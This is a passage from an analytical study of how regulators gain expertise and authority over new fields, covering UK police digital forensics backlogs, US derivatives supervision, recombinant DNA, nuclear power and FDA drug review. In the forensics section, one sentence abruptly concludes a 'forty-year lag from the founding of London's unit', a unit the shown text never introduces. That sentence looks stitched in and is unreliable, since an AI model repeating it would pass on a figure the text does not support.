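A House of Lords inquiry heard in 2019 that 80 per cent of the crimes the Metropolitan Police investigated had a digital element, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog*. The University of Exeter's *"Ineffective" organisation of police digital forensics slowing down investigations* puts the share at 90 per cent of all cases in England and Wales.

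Each device also holds more data. *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics* (2022), by HMICFRS, the body that inspects police forces in England and Wales, reports that the average smartphone stored 16GB in 2013, while phones in 2022 could hold 128GB. That is a doubling every three years. Some phones could store 130,000 images. An examiner who finished the same number of phones in both years might have handled up to eight times as much data in 2022, but a count of finished devices would show no increase in output.

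### The 2022 inspection

HMICFRS examined whether forces understood the demand for digital forensics, could meet it, and gave victims a good service. Between February and May 2022, its inspectors visited eight police forces and four regional organised crime units, which investigate organised crime across force boundaries. They asked people in similar jobs the same questions, read management statements from all 43 forces, and visited national agencies, prosecutors and a private laboratory. Eight forces are a small sample, and much of the detail comes from what officers told the inspectors, but the size of the backlog comes from separate national data.

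Those data showed about 19,000 devices waiting in June 2020 and about 25,000 in August 2022, a rise of 32 per cent. On average, the queue grew by about 230 devices a month. The true totals were higher, because forces also held devices that they had not yet submitted to a unit.

The wait depended heavily on which police force handled the case. Some forces began examining low-priority devices within days, while others had targets of up to 18 months for similar cases. Delays also affected serious crimes. One rape victim was seven at the time of the crime and nine when the digital evidence came back and police could charge the suspect.

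The queue was for routine work. The police divide examinations into three levels. At the first, trained officers use a *kiosk*, a machine that previews and copies some of a phone's contents. At the second, a force's digital forensic unit makes a fuller extraction. The third covers the hardest jobs, such as broken or encrypted devices in serious cases. HMICFRS found that every force it visited had enough capacity for the third level, but that some units were overstretched at the second. One person called the situation at the first level "the wild west", and many forces could not say how many trained staff were using the kiosks or how many devices were waiting to be examined on them.

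Forces tried to protect urgent cases by grading each device when it arrived, before anyone knew what was on it. One force graded a device as low priority and found evidence of child abuse on it months later. Officers rarely reviewed a grade unless the investigator asked. The regional units made the queues less predictable. Three of the four had no examiners, so their investigators took devices to whichever force had the shortest queue or a helpful contact. Their cases were often serious enough that their devices went ahead of those already waiting.

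### The backlog from 2022 to 2026

Journalists were counting the devices in the queue before the national data began. The Jersey Evening Post reported figures that the Press Association obtained in about 2020 under freedom of information law, together with a count from the year before. The Independent reported from the same figures that Northumbria Police had 1,345 devices waiting and British Transport Police had 32.

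| Date | Devices waiting | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2019 | 12,667 | 33 forces | Jersey Evening Post |
| About 2020 | 12,122 | 32 forces | The Independent |
| June 2020 | About 19,000 | National | HMICFRS |
| August 2022 | About 25,000 | National | HMICFRS |
| February 2026 | More than 20,000 | National | Computer Weekly |

Much of the jump to 19,000 came from counting more forces. If the dozen forces that did not reply around 2020 had average-sized queues, the total then would already have been between 16,000 and 17,000.

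In December 2025, Jayne Meir, the deputy chief constable who leads on digital forensics for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that about as many devices were waiting to be examined as in 2022 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Police chiefs had published a strategy in 2020 that promised a transformation by 2025, and Meir said they had not achieved it. About a third of forces were using cloud storage, and a third were using tools that sort material automatically. Some computers still waited more than a year. The committee's report, *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* (2026), warned in February that the backlog had not shrunk in years.

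If the queue has stopped growing, the units may have reached adequate capacity, but the evidence is too weak to conclude this. Meir explained that forces start counting at different points, some when an officer seizes a phone and others weeks later when the unit accepts it. Several years of figures for devices received and completed would show whether capacity is adequate, but policing minister Sarah Jones told the committee that the government did not even know how many delays there were.

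Waiting times may also have grown. The *National Forensic Strategic Threat and Risk Assessment* (2026), from the Forensic Capability Network, which supports police forensics nationally, reports that waits for digital examinations rose by 32 per cent. It cites data from 2025 but gives no starting date. The backlog rose by the same percentage between 2020 and 2022, so the figure may not be a new measurement. If it is correct and the backlog really has been flat, the units must be finishing fewer devices. The average wait is roughly the number of devices waiting divided by the number finished each year, so a 32 per cent longer wait with the same backlog means about 24 per cent fewer devices finished each year. Phones that hold more data could explain that, as could officers screening out the easy devices before submitting the rest. A forecaster should therefore treat digital forensics in England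 and Wales as a censored case, with a lag of at least about forty years from the founding of London's unit.

HMICFRS gave chief constables until November 2024 to bring digital work under their existing forensic departments, but Meir said a year later that some forces still ran it through their crime departments. HMICFRS had also asked the Home Office to design a new operating model by the same date, but Meir still described that as future work for a Home Office director of forensics who had been in post for a few weeks.

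The government now plans to put forensics under a new national police service. In a letter shared with The Justice Gap, the forensic scientist Angela Gallop objected that this would place the science firmly within policing and the prosecution. A national service could pool examiners and set one way of counting, but defendants might trust its results less.

### Accreditation and staff

The government created the post of Forensic Science Regulator in 2007. The regulator told digital units to gain accreditation by 2017 but had no legal power to force them, and compliance was patchy. Parliament granted that power in a 2021 Act, and since October 2023 the regulator has been able to issue compliance notices against work that puts an investigation or trial at risk. The duty became binding almost four decades after the first specialist unit was set up.

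The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report* (2026) estimates that only 33 per cent of the work of capturing and analysing data from digital devices complied with the regulator's code in 2025, compared with more than 90 per cent of human DNA analysis. The estimate for digital devices was 19 per cent in 2023, but some or all of the rise may be due to a change in method, because the earlier survey judged the whole activity by one part of it. Only 80 of the 136 organisations on the survey platform responded, and if the others comply less often, the true figure is lower. As of July 2025, the regulator had issued no compliance notices.

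Paul Gibson, the chief constable who leads on forensics nationally, gave the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee a more positive account, saying that compliance was high for phones and hard disks. The two accounts may differ because they cover different work. Meir told the committee that forces were gaining accreditation for work inside their units, but that nobody yet accredited the kiosks or officers' handling of devices before they reach a unit.

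The standards also have to keep changing. An examiner who adopts a new tool or meets a new operating system has to show that the method still works. The second version of the regulator's code took effect in October 2025 and added the analysis of phone-mast records. Some forces were still working out how to apply it in February 2026, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group Minutes 2 February 2026* (2026). The *Digital Forensics Specialist Group Minutes 15 May 2026* (2026) record that by May the regulator's advisers were discussing a third version, which might cover digital work at crime scenes and data from vehicles.

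Staffing is harder to trace than accreditation. In 2022 HMICFRS found that forces could recruit trained graduates fairly easily but struggled to keep them, because private firms paid better and offered clearer careers. Forces also competed with each other by paying different salaries for the same job. The Forensic Capability Network still listed workforce constraints among the main pressures in 2026. It gave digital forensics the highest of its five risk grades, defined as being unable to meet current demand and having no suitable plan to do so. In the *FCN Annual Report* for 2025/26, the network's managing director writes that it has also had to cut its own headcount.

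### Money or expertise?

Police chiefs could object that none of this proves a lack of expertise, because their examiners know how to search a phone and forces cannot afford enough of them. There is a lot of truth in this. Some forces told HMICFRS that they could not afford the fees of up to £2,500 that private laboratories charged to examine a phone, and the inspectors agreed that the service needed more money. In 2026 some heads of digital forensics told the Forensic Capability Network that, for the first time, they could not afford to keep using outside laboratories.

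But clearing the backlog once would cost only about £62.5 million, at £2,500 for each of 25,000 devices. That is about an eighth of the £500 million to £550 million that Gibson roughly estimates forces spend on their own forensic work, physical and digital together. Some computers may cost more to examine than a phone, and private laboratories might not have room for all the devices. Even so, the backlog has lasted for years at roughly this price, which suggests that the people who control budgets did not think it was worth clearing or did not know how large it was.

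The inspection supports that explanation. Finance officers admitted to HMICFRS that they knew little or nothing about digital forensics. Unit managers requested money one item at a time, without a longer-term plan. Only two of the forces that inspectors visited had turned the national strategy into a local plan, and few could measure their own demand. Some forces did not apply for available grants. Others received vans equipped to examine devices at crime scenes but left them unused because they lacked trained staff.

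Investigators' lack of knowledge also increased the workload. They received minimal training in digital evidence, and those working on common crimes could rarely get a specialist to advise them at the scene. Many therefore seized too many devices and asked the unit to examine them all. Investigators complained that prosecutors also requested extra data just in case. According to the Forensic Capability Network, later evidence suggests that a significant proportion of examinations contribute nothing to the outcome of an investigation. In these cases, a better-informed detective would have spared the examiner the work.

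The forces that did well had put someone with authority in charge. Bedfordshire Police appointed a senior leader who reported directly to its chief officers, bought new technology, and sent trained digital investigators to crime scenes to decide what was worth seizing. Its unit then received fewer devices and examined them faster, and its backlog fell. In the City of London, a supervisor agreed with prosecutors which devices to examine first, and the prosecutors' demands decreased. Greater Manchester Police halved the time needed to examine devices in child exploitation cases by automating part of the work. HMICFRS saw the same link between strong leadership and good performance elsewhere. However, these are a few successes that inspectors singled out, and Bedfordshire got new money and new management at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

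Attempts to improve management can also go wrong. Researchers at the University of Exeter studied how 35 forces organised requests for examinations between 2012 and 2022. Many had adopted a scoring tool to prioritise cases, but it gave officers and examiners extra tasks that affected the speed of their work. Forces rarely shared these lessons, so one could repeat another's mistake.

At least one laboratory, the Arkansas State Crime Laboratory, has cleared its backlog. Phones there used to wait months to be examined, but by June 2026 every phone case had been assigned to an examiner, and none dated from before March. Forensic's *Arkansas Crime Lab Eliminates Digital Evidence Backlog* attributes the improvement to extra staff and a better workflow. A few months without a backlog is too short a record to show that the laboratory has adequate capacity.

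## The supervision of financial derivatives

In the 1990s, American financial supervisors employed specialists who could judge the mathematics of derivatives, but no federal agency had the power to inspect many of the firms that sold them. This was nearly the opposite of the problem police forces had with phones, which they had the power to examine but not the staff. Congress gave federal agencies most of the missing authority over derivatives in 2010, twenty-nine years after the first large currency swap. Much of the new work went to an agency that had about as many staff as it had in the early 1990s.

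### What a swap is worth

In a *swap*, two parties agree to make payments to each other for a set period. Suppose a bank promises to pay a company 5 per cent a year on $10 million for five years, and the company promises to pay the bank the market interest rate on the same amount. The $10 million is the swap's *notional amount*. It is used only to calculate the payments and never changes hands. If the market rate rises to 6 per cent and stays there, the bank gains a net $100,000 a year, and the swap is worth about $421,000 to it today. If the rate falls to 3 per cent and stays there, the bank loses $200,000 a year, and the swap becomes a debt of about $916,000.

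A supervisor who knows only the notional amount therefore knows little about the danger. The bank loses money if rates move against it, or if they move in its favour and the company cannot pay. GAO (1994) surveyed 14 large American financial firms and found that they had $114 billion at risk from defaults on their derivatives, which was 1.8 per cent of the notional amount.

A large dealer holds thousands of contracts that partly cancel each other out, so it needs a mathematical model to estimate its overall exposure. The most common measure is *value at risk*, a loss the bank expects to exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in a hundred. In the example, a change of 0.01 percentage points in interest rates alters the swap's value by about $4,300. If daily changes in rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.06 points, rates will move against the bank by more than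 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.14 points, on one day in a hundred. The swap's one-day value at risk is therefore about $60,000.

That figure depends on the bank's assumptions. If the bank took its standard deviation from calm years and rates now move twice as much, the correct figure is about $120,000. Value at risk also doesn't show how much the bank could lose on the hundredth day. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, stressed this limitation to bankers and examiners in *Risk Management* (1999). OCC examiners had to be able to analyze such a model themselves, or they would have had to accept the bank's own figure.

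### From the first swap to written standards

IBM and the World Bank made the first large currency swap in 1981. IBM had debts in Swiss francs and German marks, and the World Bank wanted to borrow in those currencies. The World Bank borrowed dollars instead, and the two agreed to cover each other's payments. Banks later became dealers in swaps, so a company no longer had to find a partner with exactly the opposite needs.

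Swaps did not fit the way American law divided financial supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw securities, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversaw futures, and bank supervisors oversaw banks' activities. *From bombs to boons* (Lockwood, 2020), a study of how American regulators' views of derivatives changed before 2008, cites research suggesting that currency swaps escaped scrutiny in the 1980s because they matched none of the existing categories. In 1993 the CFTC exempted non-standardised swaps negotiated privately between two parties, according to *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, a critical account by the advocacy group Public Citizen.

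By then officials had begun to worry about what would happen if a large dealer failed. Gerald Corrigan, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, alarmed legislators and other regulators with a speech to bankers on the subject. In July 1993 the Group of Thirty, an international body of central bankers, private financiers and academics, published recommended practices for managing the risks. Its survey of 80 dealers showed that they did not yet follow all the recommendations. The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued similar guidance to banks later that year.

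Twelve years after the IBM swap, supervisors had standards in writing, produced with considerable help from the industry, but the standards were not yet binding. To force a bank to follow them, an examiner had to show that the bank was operating unsafely, which was slower and harder than citing a broken rule.

### The 1994 warning

In a May 1994 report on derivatives, GAO estimated that contracts with a total notional amount of at least $12.1 trillion were outstanding worldwide at the end of 1992. Fifteen American dealers handled much of the US trade in *over-the-counter* derivatives, which the parties negotiate privately instead of trading on an exchange. Seven were banks, five were securities firms and three were insurance companies. The securities firms and insurers dealt through affiliates (separate companies under the same ownership), which were largely outside federal oversight.

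| Dealers | Federal examinations | Federal capital requirement | Growth in derivatives, 1990–1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven banks | Every year, or continuously on site for large dealers under the OCC | Yes, mainly against default by the other party | 41% |
| Affiliates of five securities firms | None | None | 77% |
| Affiliates of three insurance companies | None | None | 100% |

Capital here means money from owners and similar sources that can absorb a loss before depositors or creditors lose anything. The banks still had about 70 per cent of the business, but the dealers that nobody examined were growing faster. The SEC received quarterly figures from the securities affiliates but could do little with them, because its powers covered firms that traded securities, and most swaps were not securities.

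GAO warned that the sudden failure of one large dealer could spread to the others and end in "a financial bailout paid for by taxpayers". It recommended that Congress put all the major dealers under federal regulation. The next day, Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told a House subcommittee that a "patchwork quilt" of agencies could no longer regulate banking, securities, futures and insurance as separate industries. *Financial Derivatives* (Bowsher, 1994) repeated the report's call to redesign the whole system.

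Two failures with large losses soon followed, and preventing them would not have required advanced mathematics. Orange County in California filed for bankruptcy in December 1994 after its treasurer lost an estimated $1.7 billion on heavily leveraged investments. Two months later, a single trader's losses of more than $1 billion destroyed Barings, a 200-year-old British bank. The trader also recorded his own trades in the bank's books, which made the losses easy to hide. The bank's internal auditors had reported this weakness, but its managers had done nothing about it.

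Congress still did not act on GAO's main recommendation. Six securities firms joined a voluntary scheme with the SEC and the CFTC, and from early 1995 five of them reported their exposures and estimated capital at risk every quarter. The sixth had an affiliate that answered to the Bank of England. GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996), a follow-up to the 1994 report, noted that neither agency had explicit authority to examine the firms' affiliates, order changes or set capital requirements for them. Insurers' affiliates remained outside the scheme. The status list for GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994) marks the recommendation "Not Implemented" and explains that, without a major market catastrophe, the voluntary scheme had removed the urgency.

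### Specialists and the banks' own models

Bank supervisors, who did have authority, were meanwhile gaining expertise. In June 1994 the OCC set up a Risk Analysis Division to help examiners evaluate banks' models. The OCC's *Key Leader Biographies* describes the division's staff as quantitative experts who each specialised in one of about a dozen lines of business. Federal Reserve examiners took apart one bank's model for pricing mortgage-backed securities, found weaknesses in a mathematical technique it used, and suggested improvements.

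The supervisors soon needed those skills even more, because a new international rule made the banks' own models part of the law. Since 1992 American banks had held capital against the risk that the other party to a derivative would default. In 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main industrial countries, proposed adding a capital charge for losses from market movements, calculated with a standard formula. Banks objected that the formula would often set capital requirements too high or too low, and might discourage hedging because it treated each type of product separately.

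The committee's final version of 1996 let banks use their own models, and American regulators adopted that approach the same year. The rule took full effect in January 1998. It works in several steps:

1. The bank calculates its value at risk every day with its own model, within limits that the regulators set.
2. It averages the results over the last 60 business days and multiplies the average by at least three. It must hold that much capital, or the previous day's value at risk if that is larger.
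3. It compares its daily estimates with its actual trading results over 250 business days.
4. If losses exceed the estimate too often, the regulator raises the multiplier. Ten or more such days can raise it from three to four.

A bank with an average value at risk of $5 million would thus hold at least $15 million. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time should fail on two or three days in 250, so ten failures are strong evidence that something is wrong with it.

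Supporters of this rule argued that large banks already measured their risks better than any formula a committee could write, and that a standard formula would soon be out of date. But the bank that takes the risk also measures it, and it saves money when the measurement is lower. Supervisors no longer needed to produce their own estimate, but they needed enough skill to catch a biased one. Multiplying the bank's estimate by three leaves room for both honest error and optimism, but it can't make up for checking the bank's estimates against 250 quiet days, which provide almost no information about a crisis.

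The models faced a test within months, when Russia defaulted on debts in August 1998 and investors everywhere sold risky assets. The OCC concluded that value-at-risk calculations had performed quite well at several banks. But markets thought to be largely unconnected had fallen together, so spreading investments across them gave less protection than the banks had assumed. Boards of directors also found that they were uncomfortable with losses they had agreed in advance to accept.

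The Federal Reserve considered going further. Under a 1995 proposal, a bank would announce how much capital it was setting aside for trading losses, and the regulator would penalise it for losing more. This would have reduced the regulator's need to understand the bank's model, but a penalty large enough to deter a bank might also have pushed a struggling one towards failure.

### Examiners inside the bank

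The OCC kept examiners permanently on site at the large derivatives dealers it supervised. (Some AI companies have recently let outside evaluators work inside them on similar terms.) On-site examiners can see records that never reach the agency's head office. In one case GAO described, the staff examining a large dealer asked for a list of everyone whose default on derivatives would cost the bank money. The bank's quarterly reports to its regulator contained only a total, but the list showed exposure to a group of foreign banks whose finances had deteriorated. The examiners required managers to explain how they would monitor and reduce that exposure.

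Examiners cannot check every trade, so they mostly check the bank's own controls. At each examination they reviewed how the bank valued its contracts, approved credit, kept to its own risk limits and reported to senior managers. They spent more time wherever they suspected a serious weakness. From the end of 1995, OCC examiners of large banks also drew up a risk profile for each bank, covering nine kinds of risk. Specialists from the Risk Analysis Division joined the examiners on site at banks with more than $20 billion in assets.

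This approach saves much work, but it depends on other people's honesty and skill. GAO reviewed examinations of the seven largest bank dealers and found that examiners did little testing of internal controls themselves, partly because the banks' internal and external auditors did it. At three of the seven, examiners had read the internal auditors' reports and assessed their qualifications, but GAO found no evidence that in 1994 they had looked at the auditors' working papers to check how they reached their conclusions. An OCC examiner at one bank had earlier told GAO that the agency lacked the resources to test controls extensively.

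Resident examiners may also come to see the bank as its managers do. They rely on the bank's employees to explain its products and work beside those employees for months or years. Moving examiners to another bank weakens these ties, but their replacements have to learn an unfamiliar business.

The way regulators are funded may add to the pressure. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up in 2009, noted that the OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision, the regulator of savings institutions, got much of their funding from fees paid by the firms they oversaw. A firm could also change its regulator by changing its legal form. As chairman of the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan defended this arrangement, arguing that the fear of losing institutions kept regulators from being too strict.

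The OCC seems to have recognised the social pressure on examiners. Its *Evolution of Bank Supervision* lists unofficial rules for them, such as drawing their own conclusions and not going into tough meetings with management alone. This evidence doesn't show how often examiners gave way, but it gives reasons to expect that some would, so counting the examiners inside a bank will overstate the amount of independent checking.

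### The dispute over authority

In May 1998 the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, published a *concept release*, a request for comments that an agency issues before deciding whether to propose rules. The CFTC asked whether the over-the-counter market needed more oversight. Greenspan, the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the SEC publicly opposed the release the same day. They feared that even raising the question could cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts.

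Four months later Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners, nearly collapsed. It had used borrowed money and derivatives to make enormous bets on small price differences, which widened after Russia's default. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's main creditors together, and they put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly failure. In its 1999 guidance, the OCC criticised banks for judging hedge funds by their reputation. Some lenders had apparently been "too timid or embarrassed" to demand the financial information and collateral they would have required from less sophisticated customers.

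That October, Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from issuing new rules on swaps, though the near-collapse might have strengthened Born's case. Born left in 1999. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 then prohibited the CFTC and the SEC from regulating large parts of the over-the-counter market. According to Lockwood, the notional value of that market had passed $683 trillion by 2008.

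The *credit default swap* was one of the products this Act left largely unregulated. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to compensate the buyer if a borrower defaults. It works much like insurance, but state insurance regulators could not oversee it. The insurer American International Group (AIG) sold these swaps on a vast scale through a financial products unit in London, and chose the Office of Thrift Supervision, a weak regulator, as its federal supervisor. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that the FCIC blamed AIG's poor risk management and the deregulation of derivatives for the company's taxpayer rescue in 2008. In 1994, GAO had identified insurance companies' derivatives affiliates as the dealers with the least federal oversight.

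The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over those based on securities. It required dealers to register and report their trades, and standardised swaps to go through a *clearinghouse*, which stands between the two parties and guarantees payment to each. Writing the detailed rules took several more years. By June 2013 the CFTC had completed 90 per cent of its share of the rules and provisionally registered 78 swap dealers. Most financial firms had just begun to clear certain interest-rate and credit default swaps.

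The Act also created databases of swap trades. GAO had recommended in 1994 that regulators keep central records of who owed what to whom. Bank supervisors replied that they could get the information when they needed it and that it changed too fast to be worth collecting. The CFTC provisionally registered the first swap databases in 2012, eighteen years after GAO's recommendation.

The absorption lag therefore depends heavily on the type of firm. Counting from 1981, bank supervisors had a binding capital rule for defaults after 11 years, written standards for managing derivatives after 12, dedicated specialists after 13, and a binding capital rule for market losses after 17. Congress imposed a binding duty on most of the remaining market after 29 years, and the CFTC had written most of the rules after 32.

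### A market 45 times larger

The new authority did not come with a comparable increase in staff. Gensler (2010) reported in *Oral Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Appropriations* that the CFTC had about 600 employees, roughly as many as in the early 1990s. Its staff had fallen to 437 in 2007, just before the crisis.

By April 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had 7 per cent more staff than 20 years earlier. The futures market had grown fivefold, and the agency had newly been assigned the swaps market, which was eight times the size of the futures market (Gensler, 2013, *Statement of Chairman Gary Gensler on Fiscal Year 2014 Budget Submission*). If the original futures market counts as 1, the agency now oversaw 5 units of futures and 40 units of swaps. Allowing for the larger staff, that was about 42 times as much market per employee as before.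 Without swaps, the increase would have been a little under fivefold.

A 45-fold increase in market size does not mean a 45-fold increase in oversight work. Checking the terms of a $1 billion swap takes no longer than checking those of a $1 million swap, while a small, unusual contract can take days. Two swaps that cancel each other out both count towards the notional total but add hardly any risk. A few dealers also handle much of the trade, and software can screen routine transactions. Even Gensler, who was asking Congress for money and had good reason to choose striking figures, did not claim that staff should grow in proportion to the market. In *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the U.S. Senate Appropriations Subcommittee*, Gensler (2013) said that the agency was "not asking for eight times the funding or staff". It requested 1,015 full-time posts for 2014, an increase of 44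 per cent.

Counting the CFTC's tasks gives a better estimate of the shortfall. The agency wanted to increase its examinations staff from 81 to 185 because it expected the number of firms and platforms it examined to more than double. It examined each of the 13 clearinghouses it oversaw every three years, but wanted to review all the significant ones annually. If all 13 needed a yearly review, the agency was doing about a third of the work, a serious shortfall but a much smaller one than the market figures suggest.

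Unlike the OCC, the CFTC had no full-time staff inside the firms it oversaw. It relied on industry bodies with regulatory duties to examine brokers and swap dealers, and could recheck only a few of the brokers each year. Its enforcement staff had grown from 154 people in 2002 to just 156, despite its new powers over swaps. By its own standards, the CFTC still lacked adequate capacity in 2013, so swaps outside the banks are a censored case, with a lag of at least 32 years.

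### Did supervisors understand the products?

The long delay has two common explanations. Either supervisors did not understand derivatives, or they understood them and chose, or were told, not to act. Which explanation is right matters for a forecast, because better training would shorten a delay caused by poor understanding but barely affect one caused by a decision not to act.

The FCIC's final report, published in January 2011, contains support for both. It blamed financial leaders and public officials who "failed to question, understand, and manage evolving risks", as quoted in KUNC's *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes* (2011). The FCIC's *Conclusions* also describes policy makers as ill prepared for the crisis. But the commission rejected the idea that regulators lacked the means to protect the financial system. It said they had "ample power in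 many arenas and they chose not to use it", as quoted in ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*.

Only Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee supported these findings, according to a newspaper report cited in Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. Born (2013) cites the commission's report as evidence that deregulation had made the financial system fragile, but Born sat on the commission, so its report does not independently confirm the warnings she gave as CFTC chair.

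Documents from before the crisis are more persuasive because their writers did not have hindsight. In a 1994 report, GAO explained how a dealer's failure could spread, identified the firms outside federal supervision and foresaw a bailout. Lockwood likewise finds, from speeches, testimony and official reports, that regulators were acutely aware of the danger to the financial system in the early 1990s. They later came to see derivatives mainly as tools for managing risk, and large financial firms as able to govern themselves. Lockwood acknowledges that public statements cannot show what officials privately believed. Even so, it is hard to argue that Congress left the market alone in 2000 because nobody had explained the problem.

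Officials also had some evidence for their optimism. In December 1995, staff from three bank regulators published a study of trading at commercial banks over the previous eleven years. Trading had made the dealer banks' earnings less volatile than lending had. The seven largest dealers had reported only six quarterly trading losses between them, four of those at one bank. With seven banks and about 44 quarters, that is a loss in roughly 2 per cent of cases. A specialist could have understood every model and still drawn the wrong conclusion, because those years did not include a crisis in which most large dealers lost money at the same time.

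The banks' losses suggest that a lack of regulatory authority was not the only cause of the crisis. The OCC supervised Citigroup's main bank, a leading derivatives dealer, with on-site examiners who could call on specialists. Citigroup still needed a government rescue in 2008. Its supervisors had far more power and knowledge than anyone overseeing AIG's swaps, yet they did not prevent the losses. They may have misjudged the risks, trusted the bank too much or hesitated to confront a profitable institution, but the commission's findings are too general to distinguish between these explanations.

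Ignorance therefore explains the delay in regulation better in the early years than in the later ones. Supervisors spent about 13 years developing standards and specialists. After GAO's 1994 report, another 16 years passed before Congress extended regulation to most of the market, and for much of that time the main obstacle was a belief that the market did not need it. A forecaster who counted all 29 years as time spent learning a new field would estimate a learning period more than twice as long as the actual one.

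## Other cases, faster and slower

DNA evidence, computer crime and derivatives are well documented because each went wrong publicly. Convicted people appealed, inspectors counted the phones waiting to be examined, and Congress ordered an inquiry into a financial crisis. Hardly anyone commissions an inquiry into a technology that overseers handled well, so official reports tend to cover slow cases. If that is why these three stand out, a forecast based on their lags would overestimate how long professions take to absorb a new field.

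One way to check is to look at cases that people cite for other reasons. Recombinant DNA, nuclear power and drug review have a reputation for quick or expert oversight, while steam boilers and medical practice have one for delay. These aren't a random sample either, but they show how widely the speed of oversight varies and what the faster overseers had that the others lacked.

### Recombinant DNA

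In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in California joined pieces of DNA from different sources and put them into bacteria, which copied the new combination every time they divided. Biologists soon worried that the usual host, *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, might escape from a laboratory and spread while carrying genes from a tumour virus.

In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford and including Cohen and Boyer, publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off the most worrying experiments until someone had assessed the risks. As far as anyone knows, the pause held. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health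 (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that set four levels of laboratory containment, prohibited some experiments, and required institutions to have committees check the work. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grant.

A binding duty therefore came three years after the first experiments, compared with eleven years after the first trial for DNA laboratories. The lag is negative if measured from the first commercial product, because the FDA did not approve human insulin made with the technique until 1982. The first experiments are the fairer starting point, because people feared a laboratory accident.

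The people who understood the risk were the ones doing the experiments, and most of them depended on the same funder. They also had little money at stake. Genentech, one of the first companies to exploit the technique, was founded only in April 1976, two months before the guidelines.

The speed came partly from keeping the task small. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover private companies but passed none. The feared hazards also did not appear, so NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978 and each experiment needed less checking. Nobody found out whether the new committees could have coped with a technology that grew more dangerous as it spread.

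### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators had experts from the start, while other overseers had to find or train them. The first reactor ran in 1942 as part of the wartime bomb project. In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the project's laboratories and many of its scientists, and it set up a committee of reactor safety specialists the same year. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors if the commission licensed them. The specialists and the licensing requirement were therefore both in place before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at the end of 1957.

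But the 1954 law also required the commission to promote nuclear power, which soon conflicted with its responsibility for safety. In June 1956 the commission's safety advisers said they lacked the information to be confident that a proposed experimental reactor near Detroit could operate safely. The commission issued a construction permit two months later. The reactor had a partial meltdown in 1966, though it injured nobody.

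Early expertise did not guarantee enough staff later. Walker and Wellock's official *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010) records that between 1965 and 1970 the commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent. The caseload per employee therefore more than quadrupled. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than eighteen months.

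Congress split the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a study of British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, likewise warns that giving a regulator a second duty to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety without much benefit to the public. The study relies on case studies and interviews, so it is better evidence of how the two duties come into conflict than of how often they do.

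One lasting advantage for the regulator is that it has few sites to watch. The United States has fewer than 60 nuclear power plants, and the commission can keep resident inspectors at all of them.

### Drug review after 1992

American drug review is the clearest example of money buying speed. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have judged the evidence that it is safe and effective. The agency had done this work since 1938, but by the early 1990s it had too few reviewers and could not afford computers for all of them, according to its 2005 account, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*. American patients waited for medicines that Europeans could already get.

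The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made drug companies pay towards the FDA's drug reviews, and in return the agency promised to finish most of them by a deadline. To keep the fees from replacing public money, Congress let the agency collect them only if it kept spending as much of its ordinary budget on drug review as before, adjusted for inflation. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) reports that staff working on drug reviews rose by 84 per cent in eight years, or nearly 8 per cent a year.

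| | Start | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review staff | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) | GAO |
| Review staff | 1,277 (1992) | 2,503 (2004) | FDA |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) | GAO |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) | GAO |
| Standard drugs and biologics | 22.1 months (1993) | 13.8 months (2003) | FDA |
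| Priority drugs and biologics | 13.2 months (1993) | 6.4 months (2003) | FDA |

Priority drugs are those the FDA expects to be a significant advance on existing treatments. The FDA's median approval times differ from GAO's partly because the FDA includes biologics, such as vaccines and proteins made in living cells. Approval times fell substantially by either measure.

The fastest improvement came early, when the median time for priority drugs fell from 21 months to 5 in two years. Later results were more mixed. For standard drugs with a new active ingredient, the median time rose from about 13 months in 1998 to about 20 in 2000. A reviewer could meet the deadline by sending the company a letter listing the remaining problems, which started another round of review. Between 1998 and 2001, the share of approved standard applications that needed only one round fell from 54 to 37 per cent.

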